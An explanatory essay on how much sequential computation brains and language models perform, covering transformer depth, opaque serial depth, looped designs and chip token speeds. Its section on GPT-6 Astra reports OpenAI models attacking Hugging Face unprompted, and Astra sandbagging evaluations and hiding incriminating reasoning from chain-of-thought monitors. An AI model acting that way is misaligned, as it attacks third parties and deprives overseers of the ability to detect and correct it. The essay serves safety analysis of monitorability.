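Alan Turing based the Turing machine, which he introduced in a 1936 paper, on a person doing a calculation. He imagined this person writing symbols in the squares of an exercise book, looking at only a few squares at a time, and following rules that depended on those symbols and on a limited number of states of mind. In the machine, a paper tape replaced the exercise book. Stanislas Dehaene's 2006 lecture slides for the Collège de France list this model's assumptions about the mind, including that only one mental object is in awareness at a time and that people build complex operations by consciously carrying out a series of simple ones.

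Turing proved that a single machine with a fixed, finite set of rules can imitate any other such machine if its tape contains a description of that machine. Each step consists of reading a symbol, looking up a rule, writing a symbol and moving to a neighboring square, all of which a literate person can do. So with enough paper, time and care, a person can carry out any algorithm that a computer can, including those for inherently serial problems. The paper is essential because working memory alone holds too little for most algorithms.

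Paper also lets a person resume a chain of steps after their attention has failed. Turing noted that a human computer, meaning a person doing calculations, could stop, forget everything and return later, provided that they left a note explaining how to continue. The note takes the place of a state of mind and could also let someone else take over, so the length of a calculation need not be limited by one person's memory or lifespan.

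Rule 110 is a good test because it is believed that no fast parallel shortcut can predict its row of cells. Finding the state of one cell after 100 updates means filling in 10,000 squares on a grid, each from the three above it. At one square a second, that takes a person just under three hours. A thousand updates means a million squares, or about 35 eight-hour days. The work is tedious, but each step is easy and the whole grid can be checked.

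The checking matters because even an error rate of one square in 10,000 would leave about a hundred mistakes in the larger grid, and some would spread. William Shanks, an English amateur mathematician, published 707 decimal places of pi in 1873 after years of calculating by hand. In the 1940s, D. F. Ferguson found that Shanks had gone wrong at the 528th place.

Reading and writing slow the work further. At 10 bits per second, a person needs more than three minutes to copy one 617-digit number from Rivest's puzzle, before doing any arithmetic with it.

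The claim that the brain cannot carry out sequential computations longer than a hundred steps is therefore false, whether it refers to someone thinking for ten seconds or working through a grid for a month. Bostrom's more careful claim, that the brain cannot perform such computations rapidly, is correct. Even with perfect memory and no mistakes, a person would need 28 to 69 hours without a break to perform a million successive mental operations at 100 to 250 milliseconds each. Ten billion would take 32 to 79 years.

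## How much serial computation an AI model does

A language model that writes out its working is much like a person calculating with pen and paper. It produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using everything it has written so far as input for the next. The number of steps it can take in sequence depends on the depth of the network it runs for each token and on how many tokens it writes.

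### One token through the layers

Brown-Cohen and colleagues traced, operation by operation, how a token passes through Gemma 3 1B, a small transformer that Google has made public. The model looks the token up in a table and gets a list of 1,152 numbers. This list passes through 26 layers in order, and each layer adjusts it. After the last layer, the model uses the list to score all 262,144 tokens in its vocabulary and picks the next token.

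Each layer has two parts. Attention compares the current token with earlier ones and brings in information from those that match best. In "Anna gave the dog its dinner", it can bring information about "dog" to "its". A small feedforward network then processes the result for each token separately. A layer processes all the tokens of a prompt at the same time, so a longer prompt adds more work, which is done in parallel.

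The layers have to run one after another, because each works on the output of the one before. Attention doesn't lengthen this chain, since a layer can read only what lower layers have produced for earlier tokens. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) call these stored results "depth-frozen" in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*. Layer 10's output for "dog" is available to layers 11 to 26 when the model processes later tokens, but never to layers 1 to 10.

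Gemma 3 1B runs 26 layers in sequence to produce each token, whether the prompt is a greeting or a chess problem. A single forward pass can't be extended for a harder problem, whereas a person can think longer about a hard chess move.

### What a fixed number of layers rules out

In 2023, the computer scientists William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved a formal version of this limit. If a transformer has a fixed number of layers and uses numbers of limited precision, one forward pass can solve only problems in TC0, the class of problems that constant-depth threshold circuits can solve.

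If the shell game is outside TC0, as theorists believe, then every transformer has some number of shuffles beyond which it can't reliably find the ball in one pass. The theorem doesn't give that number, and it could be large. Since 1,024 shuffles take only ten rounds of pairing, 26 layers might well be enough if the model learns this method in training.

In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), Zhiyuan Li and colleagues proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve any problem that a circuit with *T* gates can solve, if the transformer first writes roughly *T* intermediate tokens, called a chain of thought, before it answers.

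In the proof, the model computes the circuit one gate at a time. Attention fetches the gate's inputs from the prompt or from tokens the model has already generated, the rest of the network computes the gate's output, and the model outputs the result as the next token. The circuit's depth doesn't affect how many tokens this takes, so a thousand gates in a single long chain need about as many as a thousand side by side.

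They also proved that without intermediate tokens, a transformer whose numbers have a fixed precision can solve only problems in AC0, a smaller class than TC0. AC0 contains the problems that constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve. If there are too many switches, such circuits cannot tell whether an odd number of them are on.

Li and colleagues then trained small transformers on tasks that are hard to do in parallel, including combining shuffles, repeated squaring and the circuit value problem. Writing out intermediate results made the models much more accurate, especially those with few layers. This fits the theory, because the shallowest models have the most to gain from extra steps. But the researchers supplied suitable intermediate results during training, so the experiments show that transformers can use written steps, not that they can find the right ones unaided.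 Similarly, the theorem proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them.

### What each written token adds

Each token the model picks becomes the next input at the bottom layer and goes through the whole network. A 26-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens can therefore run up to 26,000 layers in sequence. It benefits fully from this depth only if each token carries a result that the next one needs. In the shell game, the model could write the ball's position after every shuffle, with each position depending on the one before. If it filled the same number of tokens with "let me think" repeated over and over, it would run just as many forward passes, but the tokens would carry almost no information forward.

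A token can carry little information. Choosing one of 262,144 possible tokens conveys at most 18 bits, while Gemma's final list of 1,152 numbers, at 16 bits each, takes up 18,432 bits. Most of what the network has computed stays in memory, where higher layers can still read it. But if the model needs to put an intermediate result through the lower layers again, it must either express it in tokens or, as Wang and colleagues point out, recompute it from scratch. Similarly, Turing's human computer would have to rework anything missing from the note left before a break.

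Liu and colleagues suggest that language models learn both quick rules of thumb and slower, more general methods during training, and use the rules of thumb when they can't do enough computation for the slower methods. On this view, a model that gets a long multiplication wrong when it answers immediately may still have learned how to do it.

### Opaque serial depth

Counting layers is a crude way to measure depth, because a layer has no fixed size. An attention layer contains several operations in a row, and designers disagree about whether the steps that rescale numbers between layers count as layers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind avoid this problem by counting simple operations. They also wanted to know how much of a model's computation happens where people can't read it.

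Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations that doesn't pass through something people can interpret. For an ordinary language model, the measure treats every written token as interpretable, so the count restarts at each token. A 1,000-token answer takes a long chain of steps overall, but its opaque serial depth is only that of its deepest forward pass.

An allowed operation either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to a single number. Either kind counts as one operation. As with the office clerks, summing *n* numbers takes log2 *n* rounds, rounded up.

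One of their examples is a tiny network with one input, two layers of four units each, and one output:

- In the first layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight and then replaces the result with zero if it is negative. That makes two operations.
- Each unit in the second layer multiplies the four results by weights, adds the products in two rounds, and again replaces a negative total with zero, for four operations.
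- The output multiplies four results by weights and adds them in two rounds, for three operations.

The depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. The total work is 47 operations.

The same rules give a depth of 169 operations for most of the layers in Gemma 3 1B. Attention accounts for 71 of these operations and the feedforward network for 28. Another 68 come from four normalization steps, which rescale the list of numbers to keep them from getting too large or too small. Normalization is deep because it has to add up the squares of all 1,152 numbers before it can rescale any of them. The other two operations add the results of attention and the feedforward network to the list.

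Four of the 26 layers can attend to the entire text instead of the last 512 tokens, which raises the depth of each to as much as 181 operations. Looking up the first token and scoring the next one add 48, for a total of 4,490. The largest model in the family, Gemma 3 27B, has a depth of 11,662. Doubling the length of the text adds only 8 operations to the smaller model's depth and 20 to the larger one's.

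These figures are upper bounds, since another arrangement of the same computation might have a shorter longest chain. Working them out by hand can take hours, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that does it in seconds, though its results are about 28 percent higher than those worked out by hand. They used it on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many feedforward networks. The program calculated a depth of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for a Gemma model that uses a similar number of weights per token. They infer that such designs probably reduce depth, but part of the difference is due to the mixture-of-experts model having 28 layers and the Gemma model having 48.

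### A lower count for the same model

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, put Gemma 3 1B at 1,954, less than half of Brown-Cohen's figure. The paper, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes the same network but counts operations by different rules. A single operation can be any function of two 32-bit numbers, so it can multiply two numbers by fixed weights, add the results and replace a negative total with zero. Gemma's intermediate numbers have only 16 bits, so two fit into one 32-bit value and an operation can sometimes combine four of them.

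Some of the reduction comes from reordering the computation. Dividing every number in a list by the same factor and then adding them gives the same result as adding them first and dividing the total. Gemma can therefore start its next set of sums while it is still computing the normalization factor. Brown-Cohen's definition would allow this too, because it uses the shallowest circuit, so this part of the gap comes from a more thorough search rather than a different definition. Altogether, the depth of a typical layer falls from 169 to 73.

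For a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximate formula

depth ≈ *L* × (4⌈log2 *d*⌉ + ⌈log2 *S*⌉ + 17),

where *L* is the number of layers, *d* is the length of the list of numbers for each token, *S* is the length of the text in tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. The first term comes from the large sums in attention and the feedforward network, and the second from attention's sum over the whole text. The 17 covers smaller sums and single operations.

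A model with 60 layers, a list of 4,096 numbers and a text of 2^17 (131,072) tokens has a depth of 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920. Doubling the text's length raises the depth to 4,980 and doubling the list's length raises it to 5,160, but doubling the number of layers raises it to 9,840.

| Model | Layers | Numbers per token | Depth by Brown-Cohen and colleagues | Depth by Sheffield and colleagues' formula |
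|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 1,152 | 4,490 | 1,976 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 2,560 | 6,206 | 2,788 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 3,840 | 8,754 | 3,936 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 5,376 | 11,662 | 5,332 |

The formula slightly overstates the depth of these models because it assumes that every layer attends to the whole text. Both methods rank the models in the same order and put the largest at about 2.6 to 2.7 times the depth of the smallest. The absolute numbers mean little on their own, so Sheffield and colleagues suggest that companies with secret designs report each model's depth as a multiple of a known model's.

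Brown-Cohen and colleagues also define more precisely what counts as readable. A model's written tokens qualify if it originally learned to produce them by imitating material that people can understand, and if its developers haven't since added new kinds of output or trained it to use the tokens as a code for something else. An engineer can therefore calculate the depth before training starts. But the tokens still count as readable even if the chain of thought gradually turns into gibberish during training. They discuss tests that could catch this, such as rewording the chain of thought and checking whether the model still solves the problem. If it can't, it may have been relying on something other than the ordinary meaning of the words.

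Depth can also be high for trivial reasons. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 61 layers, runs a repetitive normalization procedure twice in each layer. Each run adds about 100 steps, for a total of 12,200, although the procedure handles only 16 numbers and uses nothing the model has learned. Sheffield and colleagues consider this a flaw in their measure. A long chain of steps makes a long line of reasoning possible, but the steps may not involve any reasoning.

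### Why depth has grown slowly

In the open models that Sheffield and colleagues examined, depth grew roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters (weights) a model uses for each token. A model that uses sixteen times as many parameters per token is therefore only about twice as deep. Developers have mostly enlarged models by making them wider or adding more experts.

The computing power used to train leading models has increased about fivefold a year. Under a common rule for using it efficiently, the number of parameters grows with the square root of computing power. If depth grows with the fourth root of the number of parameters, it would grow with the eighth root of computing power, or about 22 percent a year, and double every three to four years. This estimate assumes that developers keep building the same kind of transformer.

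By one count, no open model with a written chain of thought exceeded a depth of 17,000, and the researchers who made the count would be surprised if any secret model were more than twice as deep. Developers have instead added serial computation by having models write more. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning instead of 100 can carry out a chain of computation a hundred times longer with no extra layers.

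### Looped models and hidden feedback

Latent recurrence feeds a model's internal numbers back in as input, which gives it more steps without more text. The simplest version, the looped transformer, sends each token through the same block of layers several times before producing any text (Kahn 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*). Running 60 layers twice gives the depth of a 120-layer model with half as many layers to store. Kahn reports that in some studies, looped models matched standard ones with 50 to 90 percent less computing power.

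The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka points out that reusing layers doesn't stop a model from writing a chain of thought. It adds hidden computation before each token, just as extra layers do. Kahn also writes that the final answer is a looped model's only readable output, which isn't true of looping in general. But with more computation behind each token, the model may need fewer written steps.

Other designs skip writing a token between steps. In COCONUT, a method from Meta, the model uses the list of numbers from its last layer directly as its next input. Each such step adds the depth of a full forward pass. A thousand of them in the 60-layer example would form a hidden chain of about 4.9 million operations, compared with 4,920 in the ordinary version.

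Wang and colleagues introduced the full-bandwidth transformer in August 2026. It feeds both the written token and the final list of numbers back into the model. The token determines how much of each number gets through. Combining the two takes less than 1 percent of the computation in a forward pass.

The harder part is training. A standard transformer can learn from every position in a text at once, because the text already contains the correct tokens. With feedback, each position also needs the final output from the position before, which would force the model to go through the text one token at a time. Wang and colleagues instead run the whole text through the model two or three times, and each run uses the previous run's outputs, shifted along by one position. A model trained with at most two runs became unstable when the feedback continued for longer. Using three runs for 3 percent of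 the training batches made it stable, even over a thousand rounds of feedback.

Their models had a billion parameters and trained on up to 400 billion tokens. They matched or nearly matched standard models trained on about 1.5 times as much text, and often wrote shorter chains of thought. The gain is useful but modest, and it doesn't show that the models carry out long hidden calculations. Three runs train the feedback over only two tokens at a time, so the training doesn't directly reward reasoning that stays hidden for hundreds of tokens.

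Wang and colleagues state that their design has "no added asymptotic depth at decoding time", which is correct. An ordinary transformer also has to finish one token before starting the next, so writing *T* tokens with *L* layers gives a chain of about *T* × *L* layers with or without the feedback. But the feedback greatly increases the opaque serial depth. In an ordinary model, this chain has to go through a written token every *L* layers, whereas a full-bandwidth transformer can carry a result across a thousand tokens without putting it into words.

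| Design | Longest chain without readable text |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | One forward pass |
| Transformer that runs all its layers *k* times per token | *k* forward passes |
| COCONUT with *n* hidden steps | About *n* forward passes |
| Full-bandwidth transformer writing *n* tokens | About *n* forward passes |
| Model that keeps rewriting a memory people can't read | No fixed limit |

Passing hidden information from token to token doesn't always create a long chain of serial steps. Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, updates a hidden memory after each token, but these updates can be computed in parallel, as a running total can. Sheffield and colleagues therefore assign Mamba only moderately more depth than a comparable transformer, even though engineers usually run it one token at a time.

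### GPT-6 Astra and the people who read its reasoning

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, days after The Information reported that the model used looping in part of its design. According to Kahn, OpenAI researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, criticized the report for causing undue alarm and said they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Sheffield and colleagues also quote Pachocki as saying that the depth of OpenAI's current leading models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

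That rules out a hidden chain thousands of forward passes long, but a substantial increase is still possible. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's depth, and the models between it and Astra may have been shallower. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors. At the usual rate of growth, even a doubling would take more than three years.

Safety researchers care about this because reading a model's chain of thought is one of the main ways to catch it misbehaving. If a harmful plan takes more steps than fit into one forward pass, some of the planning has to appear in the text. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own initiative. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could work out what had happened. Deeper hidden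 computation would let a model do more planning before any of it had to appear in the text.

OpenAI acknowledges in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has better control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being caught. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and takes this as a reason to think Astra can evade monitoring mainly on tasks that need little reasoning.

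It is unclear whether greater depth contributed to this. Gizmodo reports that Tomek Korbak, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, attributed the decline to the models' growing intelligence rather than to changes in their architecture. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) gives several reasons, including that models have become better at manipulating their own reasoning and much smarter even when they don't write it out. Sheffield and colleagues consider the public evidence consistent with greater depth being a significant cause. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to compare equally capable models of different depths, which nobody outside OpenAI can do with Astra.

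A model can also get better at hidden reasoning by learning to do more with the same number of layers. Low depth therefore limits how long a hidden chain of reasoning can be, but doesn't guarantee that the model will write down everything of interest.

Some critics worry less about Astra than about what other companies will do next. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard. Constantin notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) that Pachocki had co-written a 2025 paper asking developers to report how easy their models' reasoning is to monitor. Sheffield and colleagues want companies to report depth as well.

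### The brain on the same scale

Brown-Cohen's rules also allow a rough, purely illustrative comparison with the brain. Suppose a neuron has 10,000 inputs. It weights each one by the strength of its synapse (one serial operation), adds them up (14 operations, since log2 10,000 is about 13.3) and compares the total with a threshold (one more). That makes 16 serial operations per neuron, or about 1,600 for a hundred neurons in a row. If only 35 neural steps fit in half a second, the total is 560.

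Gemma 3 1B has a depth of up to 4,490 sequential steps per token, and ten of its 26 layers together have more depth than a chain of a hundred neurons. So even a small language model can take more steps in sequence before writing one word than the brain can take in half a second. The exact ratio isn't reliable, because the brain's figure could be several times higher if a neuron's branches compute as much as some simulations suggest. The comparison also ignores that the network's numbers are far more precise than the signals between neurons.

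The count for a brain shouldn't stop at half a second, though, because neurons pass their results to other neurons without putting them into words. This makes silent thought more like a looped model than an ordinary transformer. Ten seconds of silent thought allows 700 to 2,000 neural steps, or about 11,000 to 32,000 operations by the same rules. The upper end is nearly three times the depth of a forward pass in Gemma 3 27B. On this measure, a person thinking silently for ten seconds can complete a longer chain of hidden steps than a language model that has to write a token after every pass.

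The model's advantage in serial computation comes from generating text. Gemma 3 27B can perform a chain of up to 11.7 million operations while generating a thousand tokens. If each neural step counts as 16 operations and takes 5 to 10 milliseconds, a chain of neurons would need one to two hours to match that.

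## How fast AI systems take their steps

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra writes about 50 tokens a second, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Sonnet 5*. A chip whose clock ticks 1.4 billion times a second would tick 28 million times per token. By one count, no open model with a written chain of thought needs more than about 17,000 successive operations per token. Even at eight ticks per operation, those operations would take less than 1 percent of the time. The rest goes to fetching data, waiting for other chips, and doing work that could run in parallel if the chip had more room.

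### What takes time in producing one token

A layer mostly multiplies a list of numbers by large tables of weights. A processor has room for only a small part of these tables, so most systems keep them in separate memory chips beside it and fetch the weights again for every token. When the model writes for a single user, the processor uses each weight for one multiplication and one addition, then discards it to make room for the next.

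*Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) gives the standard formula for the time this takes,

time per token ≈ (*W* + *K*) / *B*,

where *W* is the size of the weights, *K* is the size of the stored results for earlier tokens, and *B* is the amount of data the memory can deliver per second. A model with 8 billion weights of two bytes each takes up 16 gigabytes. NVIDIA's H100 chip can read 3,350 gigabytes a second, so it needs at least 4.8 milliseconds per token and can't exceed about 210 tokens a second. The cheaper L4 reads 300 gigabytes a second and can't exceed 19. Measurements on four chips turned the expected ranking by cost per token upside down, which suggests that real chips gain less from faster memory than the formula predicts.

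Once the processor has fetched a weight, it can use it for many users in little more time than for one. Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Efficient LLM Inference* that 128 chips running Llama 3 405B, a model with 405 billion weights, could generate 776 tokens a second for one user, or 337,000 a second in total if each user received only 28. Companies that sell tokens therefore have a strong reason to serve each user slowly. Until recently, users had little reason to object, since people read only about 4 to 7 tokens a second.

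The multiplications also involve delays. On NVIDIA's A100 chip, reading from the larger of two on-chip caches takes 200 to 350 clock ticks. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a 2024 post by Ege Erdil, adds up such delays and finds that even the smallest matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 ticks. One large enough to use the whole chip takes about 100 microseconds.

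When the weights are divided among several chips, the chips can read them in parallel, but each chip has only part of every sum. Twice in each layer, the chips have to exchange and add these partial results before they can continue. Taneja, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *SiFAR*, timed a model with 8 billion weights and found that going from one chip to eight cut the time per token only from 2.73 to 1.43 milliseconds. The exchanges took 30 percent of those 1.43 milliseconds.

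The chips spend much of that delay waiting rather than sending data. Before an exchange, each chip checks that the others have finished their calculations, and afterward it may have to check that they have read its results. Taneja and colleagues let the chips start fetching data before confirming that it is ready. The chips check afterward and repeat the exchange if they fetched too early. Along with two other changes, this made the model 18.6 percent faster.

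Synchronization limits speed as the serial part of a job does in Amdahl's law. In the calculations by Davies and colleagues, 128 chips run Llama 3 405B only nine times as fast as eight chips. Reading the weights takes the 128 chips about three quarters of a millisecond per token. Three exchanges in each of the model's 126 layers, at 1.5 microseconds each, add another 0.57 milliseconds. Even with infinitely fast memory, those exchanges would hold the system to under 1,800 tokens a second.

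### Erdil's estimate

Erdil assumed a model with about 100 layers, each containing two large multiplications that must run one after the other. At 100 microseconds each, the 200 multiplications for each token take 20 milliseconds, which allows 50 tokens a second.

That is 10,000 successive matrix multiplications a second, compared with about 200 neural steps a second at 5 milliseconds each. A matrix multiplication is reasonably comparable to a neural step, because in both cases each unit adds up many weighted inputs. By this measure, the machine is about 50 times faster than the brain, rather than a million or ten million times.

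The estimate assumes that the chip's owner wants to keep it fully busy. If each multiplication instead took the minimum of 4.5 microseconds, 200 of them would take 0.9 milliseconds, and the model could write about 1,100 tokens a second. So 50 tokens a second was not a physical limit, even in 2024.

Erdil also argued that there is "no meaningful sense" in which today's models think faster than people. The brain performs the equivalent of perhaps 10^15 operations a second, and one forward pass takes 10^11 to 10^12, so a brain has enough computing power to produce 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. But this argument counts total operations and ignores how many must happen in sequence. At 1,000 tokens a second, a 100-layer model runs 100,000 layers in succession every second. Neurons can take at most a few hundred successive steps in that time, which is far too few to run such a model at that speed.

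Erdil argues more convincingly that speed means little without quality. A model generating 50 tokens a second writes perhaps 20 words a second, while a person typing quickly writes one or two. Computers multiply large numbers at least ten billion times faster than people, but judging by speed alone would make a pocket calculator a faster thinker than GPT-4.

### Smaller models, on-chip memory and more power

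The easiest way to speed up a model is to make it smaller, with fewer layers to run and fewer weights to read, but this usually makes its answers worse. Davies and colleagues concluded that better hardware could easily exceed 2,000 tokens a second per user, but that reaching 10,000 would require smaller models, shorter texts or new methods.

One such method, speculative decoding, has a small model guess the next several tokens and the large model check them all in a single pass. NVIDIA used it in May 2025 to generate more than 1,000 tokens a second for one user on eight Blackwell chips, running Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion weights (insideHPC, *NVIDIA Reports Blackwell Surpasses 1000 TPS/User Barrier with Llama 4 Maverick*, 2025). When the guesses are right, one pass of the large model produces several tokens, so the number of tokens per second is higher than the number of sequential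 forward passes the large model makes per second.

Another approach is to keep the weights on the processor. Cerebras, an American chip company, makes a chip 21.5 centimeters on a side from almost a whole silicon wafer. Half the chip's area is memory, which holds 44 gigabytes and delivers 21 million gigabytes a second, about 6,000 times as fast as an H100's memory. But such memory is expensive and takes up a lot of space, according to *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026). A current NVIDIA chip comes with 288 gigabytes of the slower kind.

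Large models therefore need many wafers. Chieng (2026), in *How we deploy Trillion-parameter frontier models on Cerebras*, gives the example of Kimi K3, an open model with about 3 trillion weights in 93 layers. At half a byte per weight, each layer is about 16 gigabytes. The 24 layers that attend to the whole text each need their own wafer, and the simpler layers fit two to a wafer, so the model needs 59 wafers in total. Each token's intermediate results pass from wafer to wafer, while the other wafers process other users' tokens.

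Each hop between wafers takes about 2 microseconds, so the hops in one trip through all 59 and back to the start take about 118 microseconds. Even if the wafers computed instantly, this would limit the system to about 8,500 consecutive trips a second. Chieng gives actual speeds of 1,000 to more than 2,000 tokens a second for models of this size.

A model can process all of a prompt's tokens at once, and ordinary chips do that well. Cerebras and its partners have therefore started to use one machine for the parallel work of reading the prompt and another for the sequential work of writing the answer. Talpade (2026), in *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference*, describes a system in which AMD's chips read the prompt and Cerebras's wafers write the answer, producing five times as many tokens for the same electricity without slowing down. NVIDIA and Cerebras announced a similar design on December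 1, according to GeekRadar's *NVIDIA and Cerebras split an AI answer between two machines* (2026).

A commenter on Erdil's post argued that much larger speedups are possible because processors use far more power for their size than brains do. A processor gives off roughly 1,000 watts per cubic centimeter, and a brain about a hundredth of a watt. Engineers can usually make a circuit switch faster by giving it more power, so if they knew how to run the brain's computations in silicon, they could presumably run them much faster than neurons do.

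Cerebras's latest machine, the CS-4, uses the same chip design as its predecessor but nearly twice the power per wafer. Gear Live reports that its clock sped up from about 1.4 to 2.8 billion ticks a second. Xie, Shan and Chu (2026), in *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4*, expect it to generate nearly 4,000 tokens a second with leading models, up from 2,000. But extra power doesn't shorten every delay. Sending data between wafers through the network takes 3 microseconds, down only from 5, and direct links still take 2.

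An engineer who works on AI chips made the most extreme suggestion, which was to give each of a model's 175 billion weights its own multiplier. This would take about 310,000 times the silicon of one H100, but the engineer calculated that the machine could run a million times faster than the brain. Erdil replied that a brain-sized version on one chip would cover about 2 square kilometers, and that light could cross a kilometer only 300,000 times a second. The engineer would divide the machine into thousands of chips, with a cluster for each layer. No single clock signal would then have to cross the whole machine, but each token would still have to pass through every cluster in turn. The engineer also doubted that anyone would build it, because slower chips shared by many users earn more money from the same amount of silicon.

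### Token speeds in late 2026

Most people still use models at about the speed Erdil estimated. Artificial Analysis measured 45 to 52 tokens a second for GPT-6 Astra, depending on the level of reasoning effort, and 62 to 79 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. *DeepSeek V4 Pro gets refreshed* gives 78.1 for DeepSeek's largest model.

Specialized chips are 10 to 40 times faster. In May 2026, Cerebras ran Kimi K2.6, a model with a trillion weights, at 981 tokens a second, according to VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model*. In August, Cerebras began offering OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to selected customers at up to 750 tokens a second. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026) puts this at 11 times the speed of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

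Generating tokens faster doesn't speed up a whole task by the same factor. In Cerebras's own test, GPT-5.6 Sol answered the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, in 11 hours and 11 minutes. Fable 5 took 78 hours and 27 minutes, seven times as long, even though Sol generated tokens eleven times as fast. Part of the difference may come from how much each model writes.

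Faster processing can greatly shorten the wait for models that reason at length before answering. At its highest effort setting, GPT-6 Astra takes almost six minutes to begin its answer, enough time for about 18,000 tokens of reasoning. At 2,000 tokens a second, the same reasoning would take 9 seconds.

### The claim of a 10,000-fold advantage

Yudkowsky and Soares claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a machine could emulate human-quality thought 10,000 times faster than a person, even on modern hardware. They allow a thousand transistor operations, which together take about a microsecond, to match what a fast neuron does in the 10 milliseconds between spikes. If the neural step were 5 milliseconds, as Feldman's rule requires, the ratio would be 5,000.

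Some critics objected that a thousand operations was far too few. A neuron has a thousand or more inputs, and a circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers contains about 20,000 transistors. One critic would not rule out billions of transistor operations per spike.

The reply that these operations can happen side by side is right about depth, the number of steps that must happen in sequence. The book's supplement, If Anyone Builds It, specifies that the thousand operations are successive, and that they are not an estimate of how many transistors a neuron is worth. With a multiplier for each of a neuron's thousand inputs, all the multiplications finish in about eight ticks, and ten rounds of addition produce the total. If each addition takes four ticks, the whole calculation takes about 50. Beniaguev and colleagues needed a network seven layers deep to imitate a cortical neuron, and even seven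 layers of such sums would fit into a thousand ticks.

Matching the brain's width would take thousands of Cerebras wafers, a large but not absurd number, at least if neurons are simple. A brain with 100 billion neurons, each with a thousand inputs, has 10^14 connections. At two bytes per connection, about 4,500 wafers could store them. Processing every connection once per microsecond would take about 6,400 wafers at the CS-4's full speed. If it takes hundreds of simple units to match each neuron, as ELSC estimates, the machine would have to be hundreds of times larger.

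Communication delay is a more immediate problem for the claim about modern hardware. At 10,000 times the brain's speed, a neural step of 5 to 10 milliseconds has to finish in 0.5 to 1 microsecond. A signal between two of today's wafers takes at least 2 microseconds, so any step that crossed between wafers would take too long. This limit comes from current equipment rather than physics, since light in a glass fiber travels about 200 meters in a microsecond.

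The supplement presents its calculation as a bound on what is physically possible. It is reasonable as a bound, but it does not give the speed of any existing AI. Nobody knows the brain's wiring or its rules well enough to program a machine with them, and language models, which work differently, spend most of their time on delays that the calculation leaves out.

### Steps per second

The table gives the speed of each kind of step. The layer speeds are each model's token speed multiplied by its number of layers, assuming one forward pass per token.

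| Kind of step | Time per step | Steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| Conscious mental operation | 100–250 ms | 4–10 |
| Neural step | 5–10 ms | 100–200 |
| Token, GPT-6 Astra | 19–22 ms | 45–52 |
| Token, Claude Sonnet 5 | 13–16 ms | 62–79 |
| Token, GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras | 1.3 ms | Up to 750 |
| Token, Kimi K3 on Cerebras | 0.5–1 ms | 1,000–2,000 |
| Large matrix multiplication, Erdil's estimate | 0.1 ms | 10,000 |
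| Layer, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.2 ms | About 4,800 |
| Layer, Kimi K3 on Cerebras | 5–11 µs | 93,000–186,000 |
| Processor cycle, Cerebras wafer | 0.4–0.7 ns | 1.4–2.8 billion |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro runs 24 to 48 layers in the time of one neural step, and Kimi K3 on Cerebras's wafers runs roughly 500 to 1,900. A layer also involves more successive operations than a neural step. By Brown-Cohen's count, a layer of Gemma 3 1B has 169, compared with 16 in a simple neuron. If Kimi's layers are about as deep as Gemma's, the fastest systems perform 5,000 to 20,000 times as many successive simple operations per second as a chain of neurons. The ratio would be lower if real neurons perform more successive operations per step.

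The gap is smaller for whole steps of reasoning, because a model often needs several tokens to write one result. A model might use 40 tokens to multiply 47 by 36, which takes most people several seconds. GPT-6 Astra would generate those tokens in about 0.8 seconds, and Kimi K3 on Cerebras's wafers would take 20 to 40 milliseconds.

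## Longer chains against more parallel attempts in AI

Much of the value of fast chips depends on whether one long chain of tokens can do something that many short chains, written in parallel, cannot. Researchers test this by giving a model a fixed number of tokens for a problem and comparing two ways of using them. The model can write a single long chain of thought, or it can make many separate attempts and then choose or combine the answers, which is called parallel sampling.

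Suppose a treasure hunt has a hundred clues, each hidden in the place that the previous one describes. If a hundred people each have time to solve one clue, they all end up at the second clue, and more people wouldn't get any further. But if a thousand people each try a different code on their own copy of a lock with a three-digit code, one of them opens it on the first try.

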